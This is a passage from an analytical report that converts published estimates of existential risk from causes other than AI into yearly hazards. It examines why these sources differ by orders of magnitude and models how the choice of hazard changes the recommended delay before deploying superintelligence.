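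Smaller mismatches in time horizon are easy to miss when a table lists several sources together. Hadshar lists Ord's estimates next to the tournament's and notes that Ord's run to 2120 and the tournament's to 2100. Dividing the superforecasters' figure by 100 years instead of 78 would make the yearly hazard about a fifth too low. That error is minor compared with the disagreements between sources, but it is easy to avoid.

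### Forecasts that already allow for AI

Like Ord's figures, the XPT forecasts allow for the possibility that advanced AI arrives well before the period ends. If AI then eliminated the other risks or wiped out humanity, those risks would have been present for fewer years, so spreading the forecast over the whole period would understate the yearly hazard before AI arrives.

Karger reports that the median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. If every danger other than AI vanished on those dates, the superforecasters' 0.62 percent would be spread over 38 years, which doubles the yearly hazard to 0.016 percent. The experts' 3.1 percent would be spread over 24 years, for a yearly hazard of 0.13 percent, more than three times the figure in the table.

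These corrections are probably too large, especially for the superforecasters. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor entirely, or something equally transformative) would exist by 2070. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was then 1 percent. Without that assumption, their median for extinction from AI was 0.225 percent. If one person held both medians and attributed the 1 percent mainly to AI, that person could put the chance of such AI by 2070 at no more than about 22 percent. Most of the superforecasters' non-AI risk would then come from futures without such AI. They also placed more than half of their non-AI risk after 2050, which would be odd if they expected AI to have removed the dangers by then.

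The correction to Ord's estimate is modest. If AI has a 50 percent chance of surpassing humanity this century, is equally likely to do so in any year, and immediately ends all other risks when it does, the world is exposed to those risks for an average of 75 years. The hazard without AI then rises from 0.091 to about 0.12 percent a year.

Participants may also have raised their forecasts because they expected AI to help people make weapons. Williams points out that the tournament asked for all-things-considered estimates, so participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. A long delay would itself be a major policy. Great powers that had agreed to it might be less likely to fight each other, or they might come close to war over enforcing it. The published medians do not show how much weight participants gave to either possibility.

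### How the hazard changes within the century

A total risk for the century determines the average yearly hazard but not how the hazard changes over time. Suppose the yearly hazard from engineered pandemics starts at zero today and rises linearly, giving a total risk of 1 in 30 over the next 100 years. The first five years would then account for 1/400 of the cumulative hazard, or about 0.0085 percent. With a constant hazard, they would account for 1/20, or about 0.17 percent, which is twenty times as much.

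The XPT's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 allow a partial check. The yearly hazard between two of these dates is the difference between their values of −ln(1 − P), divided by the number of years between them.

| Median forecast, as a hazard per year | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% | 0.052% |
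| Nuclear catastrophe, nuclear specialists | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.098% | 0.11% |
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.00013% | 0.00045% | 0.0013% | 0.00095% |
| Nuclear extinction, nuclear specialists | 0.0025% | 0.0050% | 0.0086% | 0.0071% |
| Extinction from all causes except AI, superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.013% | 0.0071% | 0.0080% |

A constant rate describes both groups' views of nuclear catastrophe fairly well, but it describes their views of nuclear extinction poorly. The specialists' extinction hazard more than triples between the first period and the last, and the superforecasters' rises tenfold. The explanation suggested earlier for the superforecasters' answers, that later arsenals might be deadlier, would also fit the specialists' answers.

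On the superforecasters' figures, the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI up to 2030 is less than a sixth of the average for the whole period. The estimate jumps from 0.0012 to 0.013 percent at the end of 2030 only because the tournament asked about that date, and presumably nobody expects the danger to multiply overnight. The average can still be about right for a delay that starts soon. A six-year delay from the start of 2028 would fall half on each side of the jump, so its hazard would be about 0.007 percent a year, close to that average.

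### Recovery from collapse

Many of the better-informed forecasts concern global catastrophe. Turning one into an existential hazard takes another factor:

existential hazard = yearly rate of catastrophe × chance that humanity never recovers

Extinction and permanent collapse both count as never recovering.

The 2026 expert panel's answers implied a chance of about 5 percent that something other than AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100. Over roughly 75 years, that is 0.068 percent a year. The existential hazard is 0.0007 percent a year if humanity fails to recover from 1 percent of such catastrophes, and 0.014 percent if it fails to recover from 20 percent. The lower result is about half the smallest XPT figure in the table of yearly equivalents, and the higher is nearly twice the superforecasters' 0.0080 percent.

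Neither value is obviously absurd. The 1 percent figure follows if 10 percent of catastrophes cause industrial civilization to collapse everywhere and 10 percent of those collapses are permanent. The 20 percent figure follows if 50 percent of catastrophes cause such a collapse and 40 percent of those collapses are permanent.

#### Whether the survivors would die out

Luisa Rodriguez, whose estimates of nuclear war appear above, studies part of this factor in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. Rodriguez asks whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation, and works through three cases.

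- Half of humanity dies, with no damage to infrastructure or climate. Rodriguez considers extinction "exceedingly unlikely" and doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere at all.
- Nine people in ten die, in a disaster such as a nuclear war that also wrecks infrastructure and cools the climate. Extinction is still "very unlikely".
- All but one person in 10,000 die, perhaps through nuclear war combined with biological weapons. About 800,000 people are left, and extinction is "fairly unlikely".

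Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without counting climate damage.

Much of this optimism rests on the supplies that the dead would leave in stores, warehouses and fuel tanks. These could keep the survivors alive for one to ten years, long enough to learn to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and if even a tenth of them kept their land and seed, 100 to 200 million people could feed themselves. Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth at between 100 and 1,000 people.

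The other main argument is that scattered groups fail separately. If 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45 percent, and with 8 groups of a million it is 92 percent. But a 99 percent chance of dying out is much harder to believe for a group of a million than for one of 10,000, since dying out would mean that practically nobody among a million people managed to feed themselves and have children.

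This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that it understates the risk if they are linked. A long winter or a persistent pathogen could hit every group at once. Rodriguez also looked at expeditions of fit, well-equipped explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the Inuit did. Groups of survivors might also avoid one another for fear of infection and become too small to last. Rodriguez describes the study as a first step, and some of its sections reflect only five to ten hours of work.

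#### Whether they would rebuild

People who survive a catastrophe might still fail to rebuild. Rodriguez's study leaves out the chance that survivors stay at a low level of technology forever, end up in a lasting dystopia, or are wiped out by a second catastrophe. There is less evidence on these outcomes than on survival. Bostrom and Ord give the reasons for optimism described earlier, but no society has ever had to rebuild industry after losing it worldwide. Survivors would have books, machines and scrap metal that the first industrial societies lacked, but much of the easily reached coal and oil would be gone.

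The XPT's ratios of extinction to catastrophe differ widely between causes, and were 2 and 7 percent for nuclear weapons. They don't include any failure to rebuild.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Specialists or experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 2% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2% | 1% |
| Non-human causes other than pathogens | 9% | 4% |

Applying one recovery factor to every cause would hide these differences. If the seven biorisk specialists are right, whether a pandemic is engineered or natural matters a great deal.

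The factor also has to match the event whose rate it multiplies. Ord's 2 percent chance of lasting ruin applies to a full-scale nuclear war, which might kill several billion people. Most events that pass the XPT's threshold of 10 percent of humanity dead would probably be much milder, so multiplying the 5 percent catastrophe figure by Ord's 2 percent could give too high a hazard. But the product leaves out existential catastrophes that kill few people, such as a permanent world dictatorship, so an analyst who worries about these has to add them separately.

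### Averaging over an uncertain hazard

After these conversions, an analyst may still be unsure about λ by a factor of ten or a hundred. Suppose 0.2 percent and 0.002 percent a year seem equally likely. Their arithmetic mean is 0.101 percent, and their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.02 percent. The geometric mean looks like the natural compromise because it is midway between the two values on a scale of powers of ten.

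For a short delay, the arithmetic mean is correct. Over t years the chance of catastrophe is about λt, so the expected loss is proportional to the average of λ. In this example, a five-year delay carries a 1 percent risk if the high value is true and a 0.01 percent risk if the low one is. The arithmetic mean of these risks is about 0.5 percent, five times the 0.1 percent that the geometric mean would give.

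Medians have the same defect. If 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 percent are equally likely, the median is 0.02 percent and the mean is 0.074 percent. The high value contributes about 90 percent of the expected loss, but the median would not change if that value were ten times higher.

Over very long periods, the arithmetic mean overstates the risk. In the example with two values, the constant hazard that gives the correct chance of surviving a century is 0.096 percent a year, still close to the mean. Over a thousand years it falls to 0.058 percent, because humanity probably does not last that long if the high value is true. Anyone still alive after a thousand years would therefore have good reason to believe the low value, but surviving a delay of five or ten years would not provide such evidence.

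A stated probability already averages over its author's doubts. If Ord was unsure whether the hazard from engineered pandemics was high or low, his 1 in 30 already weighs both possibilities, so an analyst who trusts him should not raise the figure again to allow for uncertainty. Analysts should average across published figures only to account for doubt about whom to trust. Equal confidence in Ord's 0.091 percent and the superforecasters' 0.0080 percent gives a λ of about 0.05 percent. Someone 90 percent confident in the superforecasters should still use about 0.016 percent, twice their figure.

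The hazard derived from a group of forecasters also depends on how their answers are averaged. With AI removed, the individual XPT forecasts have a mean of about 0.045 percent a year, a median of 0.016 percent and a geometric mean of 0.008 percent. The arithmetic mean gives the expected hazard only if every participant is equally likely to be right, including the one who put extinction at 96 percent. An analyst who thinks extreme answers are mostly mistakes can reasonably give them less weight, or use the median as a summary of the group's opinion. But the median is only one input to the analyst's own beliefs about λ. If the analyst still sees some chance that λ is much higher, the expected loss from a short delay will be higher than the median implies.

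## Why the sources differ by orders of magnitude

Excluding AI, Ord's table gives an 8.7 percent chance of existential catastrophe over a century, while the XPT superforecasters' total gives a 0.62 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The two sources nearly agree on most of the familiar hazards, and almost all of the gap comes from the last two rows of this table.

| Hazard | Ord, to 2120 | XPT superforecasters, to 2100 | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
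|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 | 0.008 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 | 3.3 |
| Everything else except AI | 5.5% | 0–0.5% | 10 or more | 4.9–5.5 |

The last row combines Ord's entries for unforeseen risks, other human-made risks, climate change and other environmental damage. The tournament had no extinction questions about these, so the superforecasters' range is their total minus the named causes. It may be close to zero, because medians need not add up. Engineered pandemics account for about two fifths of the overall difference, and the last row accounts for nearly all the rest.

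Ord and the superforecasters give similar estimates for nuclear war, both overall and at each step. Both put the chance of a huge nuclear disaster at 4 or 5 percent, and the chance that such a disaster would end in permanent ruin or extinction at about 2 percent. The tournament's nuclear specialists were more pessimistic. Their estimate of 0.55 percent is more than five times Ord's overall figure, even though Ord also counts a collapse without recovery, so Ord is not the most pessimistic source on every risk.

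Estimates differ little for risks that have a historical record. Geologists can count craters and eruptions, and nuclear weapons have an 81-year history. But no engineered pandemic has ever killed a tenth of humanity, and unforeseen dangers have no record by definition.

### Definitions, horizons and unlisted dangers

Baum (2020) argues in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count. Ord's estimates include permanent collapse and lasting dystopia, which the XPT's extinction questions exclude. This difference can explain only part of the gap between Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics and the superforecasters' estimate. The superforecasters gave a 0.8 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Even if every such pandemic permanently ruined humanity's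 prospects, the risk would be 0.8 percent, about a quarter of Ord's figure. If 2 percent of them did, the share Ord uses for nuclear war, the risk would be 0.016 percent, only 1.6 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction.

The totals show the same thing. Over the tournament's 78 years, Ord's figures imply a roughly 7 percent chance that causes other than AI permanently ruin humanity. The superforecasters give about the same chance that such causes kill a tenth of humanity. The definition matters more for dystopias, which might kill few people. Ord includes dystopias in his 2 percent for "other" human-made risks, but removing that entire entry still leaves 3.5 percent in the last row of the table, about seven times the highest figure that the superforecasters' total allows.

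The difference in time horizons is minor. A hundred years is 1.3 times as long as 78. If the yearly risk starts at zero and rises steadily, the longer period carries about 1.6 times as much risk.

Whether a total includes risks beyond the specifically named causes has a larger effect. Ord's non-AI total is 2.4 times as high with unforeseen and other human-made risks as without them, and the superforecasters' is about seven times the sum of their named causes. Comparing Ord's full total with that sum gives a ratio of nearly 100. The ratio is 14 if both figures include the additional risks and about 40 if neither does.

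### Past frequencies and new technology

Some forecasters start from how often similar events have happened and adjust from there, while others start from what people will be able to do with technology in 2060 and how it could go wrong. This choice could explain most of the gap between estimates for engineered pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates from laboratory accidents, terrorism and war add up to at most 0.027 percent a century, and Ord's 3.3 percent is about 120 times that. The superforecasters' 0.01 percent is within a factor of three of the 0.027 percent, and their shorter horizon and narrower definition account for most of the remaining difference.

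Extrapolating from the historical record gives an answer close to the superforecasters', though the historical figure rests partly on guesses. Reaching Ord's answer requires an argument that the future will be very different from the past. We can't tell whether the superforecasters reasoned from the record, because the tournament collected no written arguments about extinction from pathogens. A reader of the institute's announcement described the tournament's dispute over AI similarly, as one between an "outside view" based on comparable cases and an "inside view" based on how the technology works.

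Estimates based on the historical record can still disagree widely. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) compares two published estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza causes a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes containment, but the results differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. Ron Fouchier, who made one of the estimates, argues that past accidents overstate the danger because laboratories have become safer. David Manheim, writing about natural and other biological risks, argues that history may understate those risks because people now travel more, live in larger cities and keep animals in factory farms.

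A short record is also weak evidence about rare events. In an example adapted from the risk analyst Gordon Woo, an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 percent chance of hitting the Earth each year. The chance of no impact in a century is then 67 percent, so an analyst who counted only impacts would probably set the risk too low. Counting near misses as well would help. Analysts of nuclear war have tried this, but an engineered pandemic capable of ending civilization has no obvious near misses to count.

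### Who studies the subject and who forecasts it

People who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, so a survey of specialists may partly reflect the beliefs that drew them to the field. The XPT may have added to this effect, because 51 percent of its experts dropped out, and nobody knows what they would have answered. At the extreme, if everyone who left would have given a lower estimate than anyone who stayed, the original group's median would have been below the lowest answer in the final results. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and proposed giving every participant a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison.

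Selection can also lower estimates. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work in which Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many disputed whether it could ever happen. After he pressed them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and asked what properties such a disease would need, they gave fairly similar estimates, except for one who still thought public health measures would always prevent it. None was willing to be quoted, because they thought that even discussing such an event could damage their reputations. Beard and colleagues also note that Hellman openly selected evidence on nuclear war to avoid seeming "alarmist".

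The nuclear figures roughly indicate the size of the selection effect. In the XPT, people who studied existential risk in general gave a median of 0.7 percent for nuclear extinction, about four times the median among experts outside the nuclear field. Some of that gap may reflect knowledge rather than selection. Experts on the 2024 nuclear panel, whose recruiters sought a variety of opinions, still gave five times the superforecasters' probability of 10 million deaths. A factor of four or five between groups therefore seems easy to produce, but it is far smaller than a factor of 330.

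Superforecasters are a selected group too. The Good Judgment Project, which first identified them, asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and selected those who were consistently accurate. Beard and colleagues report that the best of them outperformed both subject experts and professional intelligence analysts, but that their advantage shrank markedly on questions about events more than 12 months ahead. It is unclear whether this reflects their own limits or the general difficulty of long-range forecasting.

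Their record may also partly reflect a habit of expecting little to change. That expectation is usually right over two years, as the Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy results showed, but it is a much stronger assumption over 80 years, especially about a technology that is improving quickly.

Specialists have knowledge that a good forecasting record cannot replace. A virologist, for example, can judge whether a pathogen could be both highly contagious and almost always fatal. But extinction also depends on how isolated communities would behave and whether survivors could grow food, where virologists have no special expertise. The forecasters' record is a good reason to trust them on whether a country will test a nuclear weapon next year, but a much weaker reason to trust their figure for human extinction. Specialists have no record on that question either.

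The table lists the factors so far. They overlap, because people who find the arguments about new technology convincing are also more likely to study the subject. Multiplying the factors together would therefore exaggerate their combined effect.

| Difference between sources | Factor it could explain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 100 years or 78 | 1.3–1.6 | Constant or steadily rising risk |
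| Existential catastrophe or extinction only, for engineered pandemics | About 1.6, and at most 80 | 2 percent or all of the superforecasters' catastrophes are permanent |
| Unlisted dangers included or left out | 2.4 for Ord, 7 for the superforecasters | Totals with and without them |
| New technology or past frequencies, for engineered pandemics | About 120 | Ord compared with Millett and Snyder-Beattie |
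| Who answers | About 4–5 | Groups of experts and forecasters on nuclear war |

### Asking for percentages or odds

The wording of a question can matter more than any of these factors, at least for the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. When the question asked for a percentage, their median answers were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers.

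In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of known probabilities, such as the chance of a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and the chance of a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers.

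The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which had the larger effect. Readers of the announcement suggested ways to test these changes separately. One version would ask for a percentage alongside the same rare events, and another would ask for odds alongside more common events, such as rolling a five on a die or dying in a car accident.

Most respondents probably had no particular number in mind and took their cue from the question, so the lower answers are not good evidence of what they believe. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes combined is also almost certainly too low, because Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone is 1 in a million over a century, and it rests partly on counts of real objects.

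Earlier surveys had also produced unstable answers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes studies by Greenberg in which the same wording gave a median of 1 percent in one sample and 0.00001 percent in another, a ratio of 100,000. Each sample had more than 200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Opinion may have been split between people who thought extinction practically impossible and people who took it seriously. If the groups were about equal in size, a few extra people in either could move the median from one group's answers to the other's.

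The answer options in a survey also matter. Greenberg's respondents chose from 18 options, six of them below 1 percent. In a 2015 study by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so someone who thought the risk was one in a million could only choose an answer at least 10,000 times higher.

People also react differently to the same probability depending on how it is written. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), they generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than a "1 in 20" chance. One reader of the institute's announcement thought that 0.1 percent sounds low and one in a thousand sounds high. Someone who wants to convey that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 0.1 percent on one form and one in a million on another.

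An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the tournament's participants to be less susceptible because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader agreed but noted that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the superforecasters' answers by only three orders of magnitude, their 1 percent for extinction would become 1 in 100,000. Participants felt free to give very small percentages, including one of about 1 in 100 billion, which is some evidence against a strong effect on them.

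### What a figure below 1 percent can tell an analyst

Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.01 percent considers it very unlikely, but the figure is much weaker evidence that they would reject 0.1 or 0.001 percent. Williams reported that the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the tournament's two surveys.

Some small estimates are better supported than others. Ord's estimate for natural risks and the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens are both 0.01 percent, but the fossil record independently supports Ord's. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports state how likely an outcome is and, separately, how confident the scientists are in that judgement. Under that system, the two estimates would have the same probability but very different confidence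 ratings.

Forecasters can avoid some of the difficulty by splitting a rare event into steps that are each less rare. A 5 percent chance of war and a 2 percent chance of permanent ruin if war occurs are easier to think about, and to dispute, than their product of 0.1 percent, although the second step is still just as poorly known. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises giving a statistic in more than one format. An analyst could similarly test a forecaster by asking for both a percentage and odds and looking into any large difference.

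### What each method can support

Beard and colleagues reviewed claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods on rigor, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and practical value. About 45 percent of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to models, data or analytical arguments. The table gives their ratings for the methods behind most estimates of the background hazard, with examples from earlier sections of this report.

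| Method | Example | Rigor | Handling of uncertainty | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical argument | Leslie's use of the Doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | A starting belief, before looking at evidence |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Millett and Snyder-Beattie on terrorism and war | Low | Low | Rates of events that have a record, or a starting estimate |
| Fault tree | Barrett and colleagues on false alarms | Medium | Low | Which failures matter most and where a safeguard would help |
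| Individual opinion | Rees, Ord | Low to medium | Very low | A basis for discussion, if the reasons are explicit |
| Opinion survey | The 2008 conference | Medium | Low | What a particular group believes |
| Structured elicitation | The XPT | Medium to high | Medium | A combined judgement, with reasons and a range |

Beard and colleagues wrote before the XPT took place. Both Ord and the XPT are harder to classify than the table suggests. Ord gave separate estimates by cause and explained some of the steps, which is better practice than stating a bare opinion. The XPT used rounds of estimates and written arguments, as structured elicitation does, but not for pathogens, so its figures for extinction from pathogens are closer to an ordinary opinion survey.

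More sophisticated methods still require judgement. Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of many connected events, score well for rigor and handling of uncertainty, but Beard and colleagues found that nobody had yet applied one directly to existential risk. A network needs a probability for every link, so where evidence is scarce, the result depends heavily on the modeler's initial beliefs. Adaptations of large climate or epidemic models score slightly higher. But the original builders usually designed these models for ordinary outcomes, so an extreme result may reflect a real danger or a failure of the model.

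Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, have done well on near-term questions, but no one who correctly bets on extinction could be paid. Beard and colleagues suggest using the markets for related events that humanity would survive, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit or a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon.

Beard and colleagues think many researchers omit their reasoning or their uncertainty because including either could make them look less credible. They also complain that weak estimates continue to circulate when better ones exist, and give the example of a widely cited estimate for supervolcanic eruptions that many volcanologists consider too high. Baum argues that better analyses will require large investments.

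### Why events cannot settle the dispute

The forecasts are hard to test because survival would be consistent with all of them and nobody would be left to compare them after extinction. Suppose an analyst in 2023 gave equal credence to the superforecasters' 0.62 percent and Ord's 8.7 percent as estimates of the risk by 2100. By Bayes' rule, survival to 2100 would raise the analyst's confidence in the superforecasters' estimate only from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

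Smaller disasters would settle only part of the disagreement. A series of deliberate epidemics that each killed 100,000 people would be strong evidence that attackers had become more capable, and strategists would learn something about escalation from a limited nuclear war. But this evidence would mainly be about how disasters begin. Much of the disagreement is about whether a disaster would leave survivors who could rebuild, and only a disaster far worse than any in recorded history would test that.

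### Why the debate did not bring agreement

Views on both sides of the XPT barely changed after four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed weak evidence about the future as ideal statisticians would, but less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they faced less risk of being proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

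Debate can even increase disagreement. Beard and colleagues warn that group members sometimes move toward the most extreme views under discussion and begin to identify with opposing camps. One XPT participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness".

In the institute's later project on AI risk, participants came to understand one another's arguments but hardly converged. A concerned group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 percent, and a skeptical group put it at 0.1 percent. Karger told 80,000 Hours that different expectations about the next few years explained little of this gap. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, and the best one they found would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage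 point on average.

The concerned group and the skeptics agreed more about the next 1,000 years, giving 40 percent and 30 percent chances, respectively, of extinction or another severe outcome from AI. Much of their dispute was therefore about when the danger would arrive. Forecasters who disagree widely about engineered pandemics by 2100 might also agree more over a longer period, but for a delay of a few years, the timing is what matters.

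## How much the choice of figure changes the recommended delay

The published hazard estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. In Binder's model, a difference that large moves the best date for deploying superintelligence by decades, but it seldom changes whether waiting one more year is worthwhile.

### The best delay for each hazard

Suppose the AI risk today is 20 percent and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. Binder's rule is to deploy once the AI risk has fallen to λ/(λ + δ). The table applies the rule to four round values of λ and to the yearly hazards derived earlier.

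| Source of the hazard | λ per year | Acceptable AI risk at deployment | Best wait | Chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round value | 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2008 conference survey, total without AI | 0.17% | 1.7% | 25 years | 94% |
| Round value, used in Binder's example | 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| Ord, all non-AI entries | 0.091% | 0.90% | 31 years | 96% |
| XPT experts, total without AI | 0.040% | 0.40% | 39 years | 98% |
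| Round value | 0.01% | 0.10% | 53 years | 99.4% |
| XPT superforecasters, total without AI | 0.0080% | 0.080% | 55 years | 99.5% |
| XPT superforecasters, named causes only | 0.0012% | 0.012% | 74 years | 99.9% |
| Round value | 0.001% | 0.010% | 76 years | 99.9% |

The acceptable AI risk falls almost in proportion to λ. The best wait changes far less, because the AI risk shrinks by a constant proportion each year. At 10 percent a year, the risk takes 23 years to fall by a factor of ten, whether from 10 percent to 1 percent or from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. Each tenfold cut in λ therefore adds about 23 years to the best wait.

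The starting risk has a similar effect. Doubling it to 40 percent would add seven years to every wait in the table.

None of the long-run sources gives a hazard as high as 1 percent a year for humanity as a whole. But Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, so a nuclear-armed government concerned mainly with its own survival might use that value and deploy at an AI risk of 9 percent.

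### The cost of using the wrong hazard

An error in λ will lead an analyst to recommend the wrong wait. The next table gives the chance of the good outcome for each combination of true hazard and chosen wait, again with a starting AI risk of 20 percent.

| True λ per year | Deploy now | Wait 8 years | Wait 30 years | Wait 53 years | Wait 76 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 73.3% | 58.8% | 46.8% |
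| 0.1% | 80.0% | 90.3% | 96.1% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| 0.01% | 80.0% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.001% | 80.0% | 91.0% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

If the true hazard is 0.1 percent, an analyst who believes it is 0.01 percent will wait 53 years instead of 30, which lowers the chance of a good outcome from 96.1 to 94.7 percent. Deploying at once would lower it to 80 percent, so in this example even a tenfold error in the hazard estimate does much less harm than not waiting at all.

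Overestimating the hazard λ does more damage in this case than underestimating it. An analyst who takes λ to be 1 percent when it is really 0.1 percent recommends deploying after 8 years, which is 22 years too early. The shorter delay avoids about 2 percentage points of background risk but leaves the AI risk at 9 percent instead of 1 percent, so total risk is nearly 6 points higher. An underestimate that makes the delay 23 years too long adds about 2.3 points of background risk and removes 0.9 points of AI risk, for a net loss of about 1.4 points.

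If the true hazard, λ, is as high as 1 percent a year, waiting 30 years is worse than deploying at once, and humanity has less than an even chance of surviving a 76-year wait. An analyst can therefore safely act on a very low estimate of λ only if they can nearly rule out a very high one.

Doubt about whether to trust Ord or the superforecasters matters much less. Trusting both equally gives a λ of about 0.05 percent and a wait of 37 years. That wait is less than 0.3 points worse than the best wait under either source.

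### Delays of one to five years

Most current proposals involve much shorter delays. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even one or two extra years before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment work. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), that group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

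Another year of waiting is worthwhile if δr/(1 − r) is greater than λ, where r is the current AI risk, δ is the proportion of the remaining AI risk that safety work removes each year, and λ is the annual risk from other causes. At r = 20 percent, r/(1 − r) is one quarter, so δ has to be more than four times λ. The table gives the break-even value of δ for several levels of AI risk.

| Source of the hazard | AI risk 50% | AI risk 20% | AI risk 5% | AI risk 1% |
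|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference survey | 0.17% | 0.68% | 3.2% | 17% |
| Ord | 0.091% | 0.36% | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| XPT experts | 0.040% | 0.16% | 0.76% | 4.0% |
| XPT superforecasters, total | 0.0080% | 0.032% | 0.15% | 0.79% |
| XPT superforecasters, named causes | 0.0012% | 0.0048% | 0.023% | 0.12% |

Bostrom calls safety progress of 10 percent a year "moderate", 1 percent "very slow" and 0.1 percent "glacial". At an AI risk of 20 percent, even very slow progress justifies another year of delay under every source in the table. The choice of source changes the answer only if progress is between about 0.005 and 0.7 percent a year. With glacial progress, for example, waiting is better under the superforecasters' hazards, but deploying is better under the other three sources.

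Once the AI risk is down to 1 percent, the sources' figures lead to different recommendations over a range that includes more plausible rates of progress. If progress is very slow, waiting is still better under the superforecasters' hazards, and deploying is better under the others. If progress is moderate, deploying is better only under the 2008 survey's figure, though Ord's is close to the dividing line. The background hazard therefore mainly determines when to stop waiting and has little influence on whether to start waiting when the AI risk is high.

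The next table shows how much a five-year delay changes the chance of a good outcome if AI risk is 20 percent when the delay starts. "Brisk" is Bostrom's label for a risk that halves every year.

| Safety progress | Gain if λ = 0.1% | Gain if λ = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Glacial (0.1% a year) | −0.3 points | +0.1 points |
| Very slow (1% a year) | +0.6 points | +1.0 points |
| Moderate (10% a year) | +7.4 points | +7.9 points |
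| Brisk (risk halves each year) | +18.9 points | +19.4 points |

A hundredfold difference in λ, the annual background risk, changes the result by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points in every row, because five years at 0.1 percent a year add only half a percentage point of risk. Going from very slow to moderate safety progress changes the result by about 7 percentage points.

Delaying deployment from the start of 2027 until 2040 would mean waiting about 13 years. With moderate progress, the AI risk would fall from 20 to about 5.5 percent in that time, and another year of delay would still be worthwhile at any λ below 0.58 percent. Every estimate in the first table is below that threshold, so on these assumptions it would be worth waiting until 2040 and then longer, whichever estimate is used.

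For the shortest proposed delays, the choice of λ hardly matters. Lifland discusses a rule that would bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project's modeling suggests that this would delay AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A five-month delay would add 0.04 percentage points of background risk at Ord's hazard rate and about 0.003 points at the superforecasters' total hazard rate.

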